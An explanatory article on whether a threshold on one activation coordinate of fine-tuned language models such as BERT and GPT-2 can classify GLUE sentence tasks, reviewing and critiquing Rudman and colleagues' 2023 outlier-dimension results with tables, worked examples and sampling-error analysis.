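# Can one activation dimension of a language model solve a classification task with a linear threshold?

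## What does it mean to classify a sentence with one activation dimension?

A language model turns a piece of text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Classifying a sentence with one activation dimension means comparing a single number in that list with a fixed threshold, then predicting one class if the number is above the threshold and the other if it is below. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, found that in some models trained for a particular task, this rule labels sentences almost as accurately as the whole network does.

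### From a sentence to a vector

The models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or fragments of words), give each token a vector, and update the vectors in a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from other tokens' vectors into each token's vector, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. The smaller of the two models described in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has 12 layers, and each token's vector has 768 entries in every layer.

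Classification needs one vector for the whole input, and the sensible choice of token to take it from depends on which parts of the text each token can attend to. BERT is an encoder, so every token's vector can draw on the text to its left and right. Devlin and colleagues therefore put a special classification token at the start of every input and use its last-layer vector as the summary. GPT-2 is a decoder trained to predict the next word. Each token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's vector can draw on the whole text. According to the *GPT-2* documentation from Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library of model code, the standard GPT-2 classifier uses the last token that is not padding, the filler that makes all texts in a batch the same length. In both models, the sentence embedding is the last-layer vector that represents the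 whole input.

The "sentence" may also be a pair of sentences. BERT takes the pair as one sequence, with a separator token between them and a learned marker on each token showing which sentence it belongs to. The output is still a single vector of 768 numbers, which must represent whatever the model has computed about how the two sentences relate.

In pre-training, BERT learns from unlabelled text by filling in hidden words and judging whether one passage follows another. Devlin and colleagues warn that the classification token's vector is not a meaningful sentence representation at this stage. Fine-tuning then trains the model on labelled examples of one task. It starts from the pre-trained weights and adds a classification head, the small trained layer or layers that turn the sentence embedding into one score per class. For a two-class task, the head in the BERT paper has 2 × 768 = 1,536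 weights, while the network below it has about 110 million. Fine-tuning adjusts all of these weights together, so it can change the embedding itself as well as the head.

### Coordinates, neurons and directions

"Dimension", "neuron" and "feature" get used loosely in this literature, and much confusion comes from treating them as the same thing.

A coordinate, or activation dimension, is one entry of the vector that the model computes for a token or a sentence. In BERT, this vector has 768 entries. A neuron is a hidden unit inside a feed-forward layer (or inside a recurrent cell, in older architectures). Each of BERT's feed-forward layers expands the 768 coordinates to 3,072 hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to each unit separately, and compresses the result back to 768 numbers, which it adds to its input vector. A neuron therefore belongs to a single layer, while every layer can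 change the value of the same coordinate.

A direction is a weighted combination of coordinates. Projecting a vector onto a direction means multiplying each entry by its weight and adding the results, which gives one number. With three coordinates, the direction (0.4, −0.3, −0.4) turns the vector (2, −1, 0.5) into 0.8 + 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.9. A coordinate is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. A BERT embedding has 768 coordinates and infinitely many directions.

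### Five tasks with two possible answers

Most of the evidence comes from GLUE, a collection of nine English language-understanding tasks that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) assembled from existing datasets. A single threshold divides a line into two parts, so the rule fits tasks with two classes. This excludes MNLI, which has three classes, and STS-B, where the answer is a similarity score. The one-coordinate experiments repeatedly use five two-class tasks. The examples in the table are invented, but the training sizes and class balance come from Wang and colleagues.

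| Task | What to decide | Invented example | Label | Training examples | Class balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Is this sentence from a film review positive or negative? | "The jokes never land." | negative | 67,000 | balanced |
| QNLI | Does the sentence contain the answer to the question? | "When did the bridge open?" / "The bridge opened to traffic in 1931." | yes | 105,000 | balanced |
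| RTE | Does the second text follow from the first? | "Maria sold her bakery in Porto last spring." / "Maria once owned a bakery." | yes | 2,500 | balanced |
| MRPC | Do two sentences from the news mean the same? | "The firm will close two plants." / "Two of the firm's plants are to shut." | yes | 3,700 | 68% yes |
| QQP | Are two questions from the website Quora equivalent? | "How can an adult learn to swim?" / "What is the best age to learn swimming?" | no | 364,000 | 63% no |

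The tasks differ considerably in what they require. For many SST-2 sentences, a few emotive words are enough to determine the label. RTE can require world knowledge and has very little training data. QNLI was converted from a question-answering dataset. Wang and colleagues paired each question with every sentence in its corresponding paragraph, then removed pairs with few words in common so that shared vocabulary would be a less reliable clue.

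Class balance matters because it sets the majority rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the more common class. The majority rate is 50% on a balanced task and 68% on MRPC, where 68% of the examples are positive.

### The threshold rule on six numbers

Suppose a model fine-tuned on SST-2 gives the following values on one of its coordinates for six reviews. All the values are made up.

| Review | True label | Value on the coordinate |
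|---|---|---|
| "Warm, funny and over too soon." | positive | −4.0 |
| "Two long hours with nobody to care about." | negative | −2.5 |
| "The cast makes every scene worth watching." | positive | −1.0 |
| "I went back the next night." | positive | 0.5 |
| "The plot gives up halfway." | negative | 2.0 |
| "Loud, muddled and cheap." | negative | 3.5 |

With the cut-off at 1.25, halfway between 0.5 and 2.0, and larger values counted as positive, the rule labels the last two reviews positive, which is wrong, and the first four negative, which is right only for the second. It therefore gets one of the six reviews right. Counting smaller values as positive instead reverses every label, so the rule gets five right and misclassifies only the review at −2.5. Nothing in the architecture determines whether a coordinate should go up or down for positive reviews, so we have to choose the side from the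 data, as we do the cut-off.

No other cut-off does better here. Six values leave seven distinct places for one: below all of them, in the five gaps, and above all of them. With smaller values counted as positive, these give 3, 4, 3, 4, 5, 4 and 3 correct answers. With larger values counted as positive, the best possible result is 3, which is the majority rate. (A cut-off beyond either end amounts to always guessing one class.)

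Rudman and colleagues use essentially this procedure. They start from the coordinate's mean over 500 training sentences and try offsets from −50 to +50 in steps of 0.5, giving 201 candidate cut-offs. They keep the combination of offset and side that labels the training data best. In the toy example, the mean is −0.25, and offsets of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 all put the cut-off in the best gap. The search doesn't use gradient descent or combine coordinates.

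The rule labels five of the six reviews correctly, but the cut-off was chosen using those same reviews. A better measure is one-coordinate accuracy, the share of held-out examples that the finished rule labels correctly. The natural comparison is with full-model accuracy, the accuracy of the same fine-tuned model when it uses its whole embedding and its classification head.

### A linear head is already a threshold

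The computation for a two-class task ends in a single number, so high accuracy from one coordinate is not a discovery that a large computation comes down to one number.

Write h for the sentence embedding. A linear head has one list of weights and one constant for each class, and it computes two scores:

s₀ = w₀·h + b₀ and s₁ = w₁·h + b₁,

where the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up". The softmax function turns the two scores into probabilities, and with two classes the probability of class 1 depends only on the difference between them: it equals 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₀)). The model predicts class 1 when this exceeds one half, which happens exactly when s₁ is larger than s₀. Subtracting one score from the other gives

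s₁ − s₀ = (w₁ − w₀)·h + (b₁ − b₀) = w·h + b.

So the head predicts class 1 when w·h, the projection of the embedding on the single direction w, is greater than the threshold −b. For example, if w₁ is (0.3, 0.1, −0.2), w₀ is (−0.1, 0.4, 0.2) and there are no constants, the earlier toy vector (2, −1, 0.5) scores 0.4 for class 1 and −0.5 for class 0. The difference is 0.9, the same as the projection calculated earlier, and the probability of class 1 is about 71%.

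A fine-tuned model with a linear head and 92% accuracy has, by construction, a direction on which a threshold rule is 92% accurate, so no experiment is needed to show that it exists.

Whether this identity holds exactly depends on the implementation. It does for GPT-2's classifier, which Hugging Face documents as a linear layer on the last token's vector. The BERT paper also describes a plain linear layer, without constants, which puts the cut-off at zero. But the BERT code that Hugging Face (2018) distributes passes the first token's vector through one more layer before computing the scores. This layer computes 768 weighted sums of all the coordinates and maps each into the range from −1 to 1 with the tanh function. The model then applies a threshold to one direction of the resulting vector, so its decision boundary in the raw embedding can curve. A single direction of the raw embedding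 may still classify nearly as well, but it is no longer guaranteed to.

### Why one coordinate is another matter

It is surprising that a vector with a single non-zero weight can nearly replace w. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Diego Caples points out that, according to mathematical theories of the transformer, no dimension should be more important than any other. This is because of a symmetry: if all the vectors that pass between layers are rotated in the same way, and the weight matrices that read from and write to them are adjusted to compensate, the network produces the same outputs with completely different values on every coordinate. The normalisation steps scale each coordinate separately, which breaks the exact symmetry, but this gives no obvious reason for a sentiment label to line up with entry 42. The symmetry does not hold within the feed-forward layers, where the nonlinear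 function acts on each neuron separately and a rotation would change the result.

A rough calculation shows how well a single coordinate would classify if the label were unrelated to the axes. Suppose that two equally common classes differ only by a shift along w, and that within each class all 768 coordinates vary independently, following bell curves of equal width. For a threshold along w to reach 92% accuracy, the class averages must lie about 1.41 standard deviations to either side of it. If w points in an arbitrary direction, a typical coordinate has a weight of about 1/√768, or 0.036, relative to the length of w. On that coordinate, the class averages lie only 0.05 standard deviations from the threshold, which gives an accuracy of about 52%. The coordinate with the largest weight, roughly three times the typical weight, would reach only about 57%.

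So under these assumptions, a model could be 92% accurate even if each of its coordinates was nearly useless on its own. Real embeddings violate the assumptions, most obviously the one about equal variation, but 52% is still a better first guess for an arbitrary coordinate's accuracy than a number close to the full model's accuracy.

### One number has plenty of room

A single number can hold the answer to a complex task like textual entailment because the answer is only a label, even when working it out is hard.

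Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. For a two-way label where one class has probability p, the uncertainty is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

A balanced label has p = 0.5 and so holds one bit. If an observer can guess the label from a number with an error rate of 8%, the remaining uncertainty about the label is at most H(0.08), or about 0.40 bit (by Fano's inequality for two classes). The number must therefore carry at least 1 − 0.40 = 0.60 bit about the label. A coordinate in 16-bit precision has 65,536 possible bit patterns, so it could in principle carry up to 16 bits. Its sign alone could encode the label, with positive for one class and negative for the other.

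Unbalanced tasks require even less information. On MRPC, whose labels split 68–32, always guessing the more common label gives 68% accuracy with no information about the input. The label has an entropy of about 0.90 bit, so 85% accuracy requires at least 0.90 − H(0.15), or about 0.29 bit. That is roughly half of what 92% accuracy requires on a balanced task.

A task can therefore be difficult and still have its answer on one coordinate. The earlier layers can compare the two sentences, and the last layer needs to record only the result. But this capacity argument applies equally to each of the 768 coordinates, and would apply to a network with random weights, so it cannot explain a high score on any particular coordinate or show whether training puts the label on a single one.

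A coordinate can follow the label closely even if the model barely uses it. The head may give it a weight of nearly zero and compute the prediction from the other 767 coordinates. A threshold on that coordinate would still classify sentences just as well, but changing its value would hardly affect the model's predictions.

With 768 candidates, an experimenter also needs a way to choose which coordinate to test. The choice is usually based on variance, which measures how widely a coordinate's values spread across inputs. An outlier dimension is a coordinate whose variance is at least five times the average over all coordinates, and the principal outlier dimension is the one with the largest variance. Rudman and colleagues tested this coordinate first in each of their fine-tuned models, and finding it requires no labels.

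## How accurate is one coordinate in models fine-tuned on GLUE tasks?

At best, a threshold on one coordinate comes within a tenth of a percentage point of the full model's accuracy. Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on the film-review task SST-2 and measured 91.77% accuracy for the full model and 91.69% for a threshold on the coordinate with the largest variance. In DistilBERT fine-tuned on the same task, a threshold on the largest-variance coordinate reached only 54.39%, little better than chance. Much of that difference comes from the choice of coordinate. When they tried every coordinate in DistilBERT, the best one reached 89.42%, compared with 90.14% for the full model.

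### Models and training

The 2023 experiment covers eight models, all small by later standards. The four encoders are BERT; ALBERT, a lighter variant that uses the same weights in every layer; DistilBERT, a smaller network trained to imitate BERT; and RoBERTa, which has BERT's architecture but was pre-trained for longer. The four decoders are GPT-2 and three sizes of Pythia, a model family built to study how language models change with training and scale. The largest of the eight, Pythia-410M, has 410 million parameters. The sentence embedding has 768 coordinates in six of the models, 512 in Pythia-70M and just over 1,000 in Pythia-410M.

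Rudman and colleagues fine-tuned each model on SST-2, QNLI, RTE, MRPC and QQP, using four random seeds per task, for a total of 160 fine-tuned models. The seed determines the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. The published accuracies are averages over the four seeds.

They tuned the training settings on QNLI alone. For each model, they searched over four learning rates, three batch sizes and one to five passes through the data, using 5% of the training examples to compare the results. They then used the best settings for all five tasks. This saves a lot of computing, but settings that suit QNLI's 105,000 examples may not suit RTE's 2,500.

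The shared settings are also why they left out CoLA, the GLUE task of judging whether a sentence is grammatical. They say CoLA is very sensitive to training settings and does badly with a shared set, citing *Cramming* (Geiping and Goldstein, 2022). *Cramming* only partly supports this. Geiping and Goldstein pre-trained BERT-like models on a single graphics card in one day, and these models scored only 44 to 47 on CoLA, against 56.5 for the standard BERT. They offered sensitivity to settings as one of two possible explanations, and noted that a shared set does work for BERT itself. Leaving CoLA out was therefore cautious, at least for BERT.

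### From 500 embeddings to a decision rule

After fine-tuning the models, Rudman and colleagues used 500 training embeddings to identify the principal outlier dimension, then searched that dimension for a threshold as described earlier. They scored the resulting rule on GLUE's validation split, a common practice with this benchmark.

The search uses the same offsets from the mean, −50 to 50 in steps of 0.5, for coordinates on very different scales. After fine-tuning, GPT-2's principal outlier dimension has an average variance of about 3,512, or a standard deviation of about 59, so the search covers less than one standard deviation on either side of the mean. BERT's has a variance of 4.87, or a standard deviation of about 2.2, so each step is roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, and most of the 201 cut-offs lie far outside the values that real sentences produce.

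### Accuracy of the highest-variance coordinate

Each cell below shows full-model accuracy, then one-coordinate accuracy on the principal outlier dimension, both in per cent.

| Model | SST-2 | QNLI | RTE | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.86 / 77.58 | 90.11 / 69.69 | 61.01 / 55.60 | 84.80 / 76.04 | 90.13 / 68.27 |
| ALBERT | 91.90 / 84.32 | 91.28 / 88.16 | 66.70 / 63.09 | 87.01 / 79.72 | 90.01 / 85.37 |
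| DistilBERT | 90.14 / 54.39 | 86.48 / 66.12 | 55.14 / 52.44 | 81.56 / 75.06 | 89.12 / 71.70 |
| RoBERTa | 94.35 / 63.85 | 92.78 / 59.69 | 76.56 / 70.31 | 86.15 / 80.70 | 90.99 / 81.53 |
| GPT-2 | 91.77 / 91.69 | 87.80 / 85.90 | 61.64 / 59.74 | 78.92 / 74.08 | 89.38 / 86.91 |
| Pythia-70M | 87.30 / 72.62 | 80.14 / 62.93 | 55.14 / 53.97 | 70.71 / 68.75 | 86.88 / 70.93 |
| Pythia-160M | 89.25 / 86.64 | 85.41 / 82.87 | 61.82 / 50.00 | 74.69 / 68.26 | 89.12 / 85.77 |
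| Pythia-410M | 94.53 / 92.19 | 91.41 / 91.41 | 71.88 / 47.66 | 79.68 / 63.28 | 85.94 / 80.47 |

One coordinate comes closest to the full model's accuracy in GPT-2, where the gap is just under five percentage points on MRPC and below 2.5 points on the other four tasks. ALBERT does nearly as well on QNLI but loses more than seven points on SST-2 and MRPC. On QNLI, RoBERTa has the most accurate full model but the least accurate single coordinate.

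Rudman and colleagues report these losses as a "drop" relative to full-model accuracy:

drop = (full-model accuracy − one-coordinate accuracy) / full-model accuracy.

For GPT-2 on QNLI, the relative drop is (87.80 − 85.90) / 87.80, or 2.16%, while the gap is 1.90 percentage points. For DistilBERT on SST-2, a gap of 35.75 points is a relative drop of 39.66%. The relative drop is always somewhat larger than the gap in points, and it can make a weak model look better than it is. Pythia-70M loses only 2.12% on RTE, less than GPT-2's 3.08%, but its full model is only 55.14% accurate on a balanced task, so it had little accuracy above chance to lose.

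The published drops, averaged over the tasks, are 2.85% for GPT-2, 6.12% for ALBERT, 7.48% for Pythia-160M, 11.44% for Pythia-410M, 12.58% for Pythia-70M, 16.33% for BERT, 19.12% for DistilBERT and 19.23% for RoBERTa. Rudman and colleagues consider the method successful in the first four models.

Pythia-410M and Pythia-70M fall on opposite sides of the dividing line but are only about one point apart. Pythia-410M's coordinate does well on the three tasks with plenty of training data but very poorly on RTE and MRPC, while Pythia-70M's loses a lot of accuracy on the three large tasks. Pythia-410M's figures need some caution because they are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests a small evaluation sample. RoBERTa's single coordinate does poorly overall but gets 70.31% on RTE, which beats the full BERT, ALBERT and GPT-2 models.

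Architecture doesn't explain the split, since the encoder ALBERT succeeds and the decoder Pythia-70M fails. Size doesn't explain it either, since Pythia-160M keeps more of its average accuracy than Pythia-410M, and BERT keeps less than both.

### Searching every coordinate

BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa may score poorly because no single coordinate separates the classes, or because the coordinate that does isn't the one with the largest variance. To find out which, Rudman and colleagues fitted the same kind of threshold to every coordinate of the sentence embedding.

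A coordinate other than the principal outlier dimension can come close to the full model's accuracy. On QNLI, BERT's best coordinate reaches 89.66%, compared with 69.69% for the principal outlier dimension and 90.11% for the full model. That best coordinate has only the fifth-largest variance. On the same task, RoBERTa's principal outlier dimension reaches 59.69%, while its best coordinate reaches 91.84%, within one point of the full model.

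The next table shows averages over the five tasks. Its last column gives the percentile rank of the best coordinate's variance among all coordinates in the same model. A coordinate at the 97th percentile has a larger variance than about 97% of them.

| Model | Full model | Highest-variance coordinate | Best coordinate | Variance percentile of best coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 83.58 | 69.43 | 82.21 | 97 |
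| ALBERT | 85.38 | 80.13 | 83.67 | 97 |
| DistilBERT | 80.48 | 63.94 | 76.62 | 85 |
| RoBERTa | 88.17 | 71.21 | 87.66 | 94 |
| GPT-2 | 81.90 | 79.66 | 79.91 | 99 |
| Pythia-70M | 76.23 | 65.84 | 67.60 | 58 |
| Pythia-160M | 80.06 | 74.71 | 76.24 | 76 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.69 | 75.02 | 81.88 | 87 |

RoBERTa and BERT, which looked like failures before, come closest to their full models when the best coordinates are used. RoBERTa's best coordinates are on average only half a point less accurate than the full models. The method fails for RoBERTa and BERT because the coordinate with the largest variance is the wrong one to use.

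Pythia-70M is the main exception. Its best coordinate gets 76.03% on SST-2 and 67.46% on QNLI, both more than ten points below the full model. DistilBERT's best coordinate nearly matches its full model on SST-2 but is almost eight points lower on QQP.

In seven of the 40 combinations of model and task, the best coordinate is more accurate than the full model. RoBERTa gains the most on RTE, from 76.56% to 79.69%. Four other models (BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT and Pythia-70M) also gain on RTE, by less than one point each. Pythia-410M gains on QNLI (91.41% to 93.75%) and QQP (85.94% to 89.84%). This can happen because the classification head is trained to minimise a loss that depends on its probabilities, while the threshold search maximises accuracy directly. Picking the best of several hundred coordinates also makes a high score by chance more likely.

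Some of the figures for the best coordinate are slightly inconsistent with the earlier ones. On SST-2, GPT-2's best coordinate scores 91.43%, but its principal outlier dimension, which was also a candidate for best coordinate, scores 91.69%. Rudman and colleagues don't explain this. They may have averaged each coordinate over the four seeds before taking the maximum, while the principal outlier dimension could be a different coordinate in each seed. The differences are small and don't change the overall conclusion.

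### Accuracy rises with variance

Rudman and colleagues plotted each coordinate's accuracy against its variance and found that high-variance coordinates tended to classify better. They describe the correlation as strong for nearly every model and task but give no coefficient. GPT-2 fits the pattern best, with its most accurate coordinate at or above the 99th percentile of variance on all five tasks.

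The correlation between a coordinate's variance and its accuracy is weaker on the two small tasks. On RTE, it is mild for BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, and weaker still for DistilBERT and the Pythia models. DistilBERT's best RTE coordinate is only at the 31st percentile of variance, but its accuracy is just 55.69%, so its rank may mean little. The paper suggests that the difficulty of RTE is partly responsible for the weak correlation. On MRPC, no coordinate in Pythia-70M does better than always guessing the more common class, which would leave nothing for variance to correlate with.

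The fixed search steps could also contribute to the correlation. If a coordinate's values mostly lie within half a unit of their mean, only about three of the 201 cut-offs fall in that range, whereas a coordinate with a standard deviation of 5 has dozens of useful cut-offs. A finer search might help some low-variance coordinates, though probably less on balanced tasks, where the mean is often close to the best cut-off.

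### Which outlier dimensions persist

Rudman and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuning creates the outlier dimensions or whether they come from pre-training. They calculated each coordinate's variance on the validation data for every task and seed, then counted how often the coordinate qualified as an outlier dimension. With five tasks and four seeds, a coordinate can qualify up to 20 times per model.

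The counts in the table include every distinct coordinate that qualifies as an outlier for at least one task and seed, so a single fine-tuned model may have fewer outliers. The variances are averages for the principal outlier dimension.

| Model | Outliers, pre-trained | Outliers, fine-tuned | Largest variance, pre-trained | Largest variance, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 2 | 62 | 0.10 | 4.87 |
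| ALBERT | 3 | 60 | 3.74 | 9.30 |
| DistilBERT | 3 | 25 | 0.04 | 4.68 |
| RoBERTa | 4 | 64 | 0.02 | 13.45 |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 8 | 619.18 | 3,511.82 |
| Pythia-70M | 2 | 4 | 13.49 | 61.54 |
| Pythia-160M | 35 | 27 | 32.71 | 9.85 |
| Pythia-410M | 11 | 129 | 12.15 | 6.48 |

The evidence that outlier dimensions persist through fine-tuning is strongest in GPT-2. Its three largest outlier dimensions after pre-training are still the top three after fine-tuning, and at least one coordinate is an outlier in all 20 runs. RoBERTa also has coordinates that are outliers in every run. BERT and DistilBERT share their four most frequent outlier dimensions, which suggests that DistilBERT's came from BERT when it was trained to imitate that model.

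Rudman and colleagues' counts do not support their general claim that outlier dimensions from pre-training remain outliers after fine-tuning, regardless of task or seed. In Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, no coordinate is an outlier in more than 70% of the runs. Pythia-160M has 35 outlier dimensions before fine-tuning and 27 afterwards, so if the two counts are comparable, at least eight of the original 35 are never outliers after fine-tuning. In BERT, at least 60 of the 62 outlier dimensions found after fine-tuning were not outliers before it. Pythia-410M has the most outliers of any model, 129, although Rudman and colleagues remark that the Pythia models have far fewer than the encoders.

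A coordinate that is an outlier in every run may still classify poorly. RoBERTa and GPT-2 both have such coordinates, yet the highest-variance coordinate classifies well in GPT-2 and often badly in RoBERTa. Growth in variance does not reliably predict accuracy either. RoBERTa's largest variance rises several hundredfold during fine-tuning. Pythia-160M's falls by more than two thirds, yet its principal outlier dimension classifies well on SST-2, QNLI and QQP.

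### Conclusions and limits in the 2023 paper

Rudman and colleagues conclude that outlier dimensions can encode "task-specific knowledge" and that some models store this knowledge in a one-dimensional subspace (a single axis). They argue against a common view that these dimensions damage a model's representations and that researchers should suppress them. Because the same outliers recur, they also infer that fine-tuning adapts one small set of coordinates to different tasks. This inference is reasonable for GPT-2, where the top three outliers stay the same and the principal one works on all five tasks. It is less convincing for BERT, where most of the outliers are new.

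The paper's boldest claim is that the value on a single outlier dimension "drives downstream model decisions". The threshold experiment can't establish this because it only measures that value and doesn't test whether changing it changes the model's predictions.

Earlier work had mostly studied BERT and RoBERTa but drew conclusions about language models as a whole. The paper warns against generalising in this way. It does not explain why the principal outlier dimension holds the label in some models but not in others.

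They acknowledge that they tested only two-class tasks and small models that are easy to fine-tune. They did not test question answering or text generation, or study how model size affects the result. They expected outlier dimensions to matter in larger models too, because these dimensions persist in GPT-2 and most of the largest language models are, like GPT-2, decoders.

### Larger and newer models

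Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the threshold experiment on a larger or newer model. In the closest later study, *Few Dimensions are Enough*, Fukuhata and Kano (2025) fine-tuned BERT on eight GLUE tasks and then made predictions from only two or three coordinates of the sentence embedding. They kept the trained classification head, whereas Rudman and colleagues fitted a new threshold. On a two-class task, their method still amounts to a threshold on a weighted sum of those two or three coordinates.

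They drew sets of coordinates at random, ranked them on validation data and scored the best ones on separate test data. The top pair reached 94.2% on SST-2, against 94.8% for the full embedding, and 87.9% on QNLI, against 88.7%. On CoLA, the task missing from the 2023 experiment, the pair scored 54.3 and the full embedding 53.1 on a correlation measure where 100 is perfect. MNLI was the clear exception, with 75.1% for the pair against 83.2% for the full embedding. MNLI has three classes, so the head must compare three scores, which generally takes two directions.

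These results also allow a rough estimate of how many coordinates in BERT hold the label. Of the roughly 75 million ways to choose three of the 768 coordinates, Fukuhata and Kano tried as few as 75 on QNLI, and the top five still scored between 84.9% and 87.7%. Suppose a set does this well only if at least one of its coordinates is a good classifier by itself. If 17 of the 768 coordinates were good classifiers, about five of 75 randomly chosen sets would then do this well. The assumption is crude, since several weak coordinates could also work together, but the estimate is consistent with the finding that BERT has several high-variance coordinates that each classify well alone.

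*Disentangling Linguistic Features with Dimension-Wise Analysis of Vector Embeddings* (Karwa and Singh, 2025) ranks the coordinates of BERT, GPT-2 and a third model by how well each one encodes properties such as negation and tense, without fine-tuning the models on a task.

For larger models, the nearest evidence comes from Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. They found between 4 and 38 outlier dimensions in the last layer of each of eight pre-trained decoders with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters. Unlike the 2023 experiment, they count a coordinate as an outlier if its value is extreme for at least half of all inputs, even if it hardly varies. In most of the models, these coordinates help to predict common words such as "the". The expectation that large decoders would have outlier dimensions has therefore held up,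 at least under this definition. But the study didn't fine-tune the models on a classification task, and it had no class labels to separate.

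## How much of the score could come from class balance, small samples or picking the best coordinate?

GPT-2's principal outlier dimension scores 74.08% on MRPC, but answering "yes" to every pair gives 68.38%, so most of that score needs no information about the sentences. A small validation set, or a search through hundreds of coordinates, can also make a weak coordinate look good. These effects could explain several of the results on RTE and MRPC, but they are far too small to produce the scores of around 90% on SST-2 and QNLI.

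### Gain over majority guessing

A fairer comparison subtracts the majority rate from both accuracies:

share of gain kept = (one-coordinate accuracy − majority rate) / (full-model accuracy − majority rate).

On MRPC, the full GPT-2 model reaches 78.92% accuracy, 10.54 points above the 68.38% from majority guessing. Its principal outlier dimension gains 5.70 points over majority guessing, or 54% of the full model's gain. The published relative drop in accuracy from the full model to the single dimension is only 6.13%, which makes the loss look much smaller.

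The next table gives the share for every model and task, in per cent. The shares are calculated from the accuracies that Rudman and colleagues published and the validation-set class proportions that *Structural Self-Supervised Objectives for Transformers* (2023) lists. "Below" means the coordinate scored less than the majority rate.

| Model | SST-2 | QNLI | RTE | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
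| *Majority rate* | *50.9* | *50.5* | *52.7* | *68.4* | *63.2* |
| BERT | 65 | 48 | 35 | 47 | 19 |
| ALBERT | 82 | 92 | 74 | 61 | 83 |
| DistilBERT | 9 | 43 | below | 51 | 33 |
| RoBERTa | 30 | 22 | 74 | 69 | 66 |
| GPT-2 | 100 | 95 | 79 | 54 | 91 |
| Pythia-70M | 60 | 42 | 52 | 16 | 33 |
| Pythia-160M | 93 | 93 | below | below | 87 |
| Pythia-410M | 95 | 100 | below | below | 76 |

Correcting for majority guessing barely changes GPT-2's results on the three large tasks, but it matters more for weaker coordinates on unbalanced tasks. BERT's coordinate scores 68.27% on QQP, about three quarters of the full model's 90.13% but only five points better than always answering "no". On MRPC, Pythia-70M drops from 70.71% with the full model to 68.75% with one coordinate, a relative drop of 2.8% (the paper reports 4.12%, which doesn't match these two accuracies). But the full model beat majority guessing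 by only 2.3 points, and the coordinate loses most of that gain. When the full model gains this little, the share of the gain that the coordinate keeps is unreliable, as with Pythia-70M's 52% on RTE.

The choice of metric can also hide the effect of class imbalance. Researchers often score MRPC by F1, which combines precision and recall on the positive class. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) lists an F1 of about 81 for a baseline that always predicts the majority class.

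Simple rules have nearly matched complicated models before. In a well-known paper, *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, Holte (1993) compared his program 1R, which classifies examples using a single attribute, with C4, a leading decision-tree learner, on 16 datasets. 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate on average. Much of that gap came from two datasets, including one on chess endgames where 1R got 67.6% and C4 got 99.2%. On the other 14, the average gap was 3.1 points.

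Some of those small gaps are little evidence that the one-attribute rule works well. On the breast cancer data, 1R (68.7%) and C4 (72.0%) scored close to each other because neither had learned much. Always guessing the more common class would have scored 70.3%. Holte's attributes also differ from the coordinates of an embedding. Most of his datasets probably describe natural problems, with attributes that nobody designed to make classification easy. Fine-tuning adjusts all 768 coordinates to help predict one particular label, so a good one-coordinate rule is less surprising in a fine-tuned embedding than in Holte's data.

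### Sampling error

A different set of validation sentences would give a somewhat different accuracy. For a classifier with accuracy p on n independent examples, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the measured accuracy will usually fall within two standard errors of the true one. The table lists the standard error for a single run, using the accuracy of GPT-2's principal outlier dimension as p.

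| Task | Validation examples | GPT-2, one coordinate | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 872 | 91.69 | 0.9 |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 85.90 | 0.5 |
| RTE | 277 | 59.74 | 2.9 |
| MRPC | 408 | 74.08 | 2.2 |
| QQP | 40,430 | 86.91 | 0.2 |

Averaging over four seeds evens out the differences between training runs, but all four runs use the same validation sentences, so they don't amount to a sample four times as large. On SST-2, four runs on 872 sentences produce 3,488 predictions. GPT-2's full model got about 3,201 of them right, and its principal outlier dimension got about 3,198. That gap is too small to tell which is better, but the dimension is far above chance.

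Pythia-410M's results are much less certain because they seem to come from only 128 predictions in total. They are all multiples of 1/128, whereas an average of four runs on 128 examples each would often fall between those multiples. The predictions may be one batch of 32 from each of four seeds, since Rudman and colleagues trained this model in batches of 32. The paper doesn't say so, and other explanations are possible.

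If the total is 128, the "0.0" loss on QNLI means the full model and the coordinate each got 117 answers right. Each accuracy has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The uncertainty in the gap between them depends on how often the two classifiers disagree. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would disagree on about 20 of the 128 examples, and the standard error of the gap would be √20/128, or 3.5 points. With only four disagreements, it would be 1.6 points. A true loss of three points would fit the published figures in either case, so the result is no better evidence than GPT-2's loss of 1.9 points on the whole QNLI validation set. The small sample also makes Pythia-410M's 63.28% on MRPC hard to interpret, because it is five points below the majority rate but has a standard error of over four points.

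RoBERTa's RTE figures seem to have the same problem. No whole number of correct answers out of 277, or out of the 1,108 predictions from four runs, gives the full model's 76.56%, but 98 out of 128 does. The other two RoBERTa figures for RTE, 70.31% and 79.69%, match 90 and 102 out of 128. If the scores were computed on 128 examples, the coordinate would still be well above the majority rate, but it would have only four more correct answers than the full model.

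### Choosing the best of 768 coordinates

Rudman and colleagues chose the principal outlier dimension by variance, without looking at labels, so its score is largely free of selection bias. The score for the "best" coordinate is more susceptible. They don't say whether they picked that coordinate by its accuracy on the training data or on the validation data also used to compute the published score.

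If none of a model's 768 coordinates carried any information about entailment, a threshold on each would classify about half of the 277 RTE pairs correctly, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/277), or 3.0 percentage points. The highest of 768 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.16 standard deviations above the mean. Picking the best coordinate on the validation data would therefore give a score of 59% to 60% by chance.

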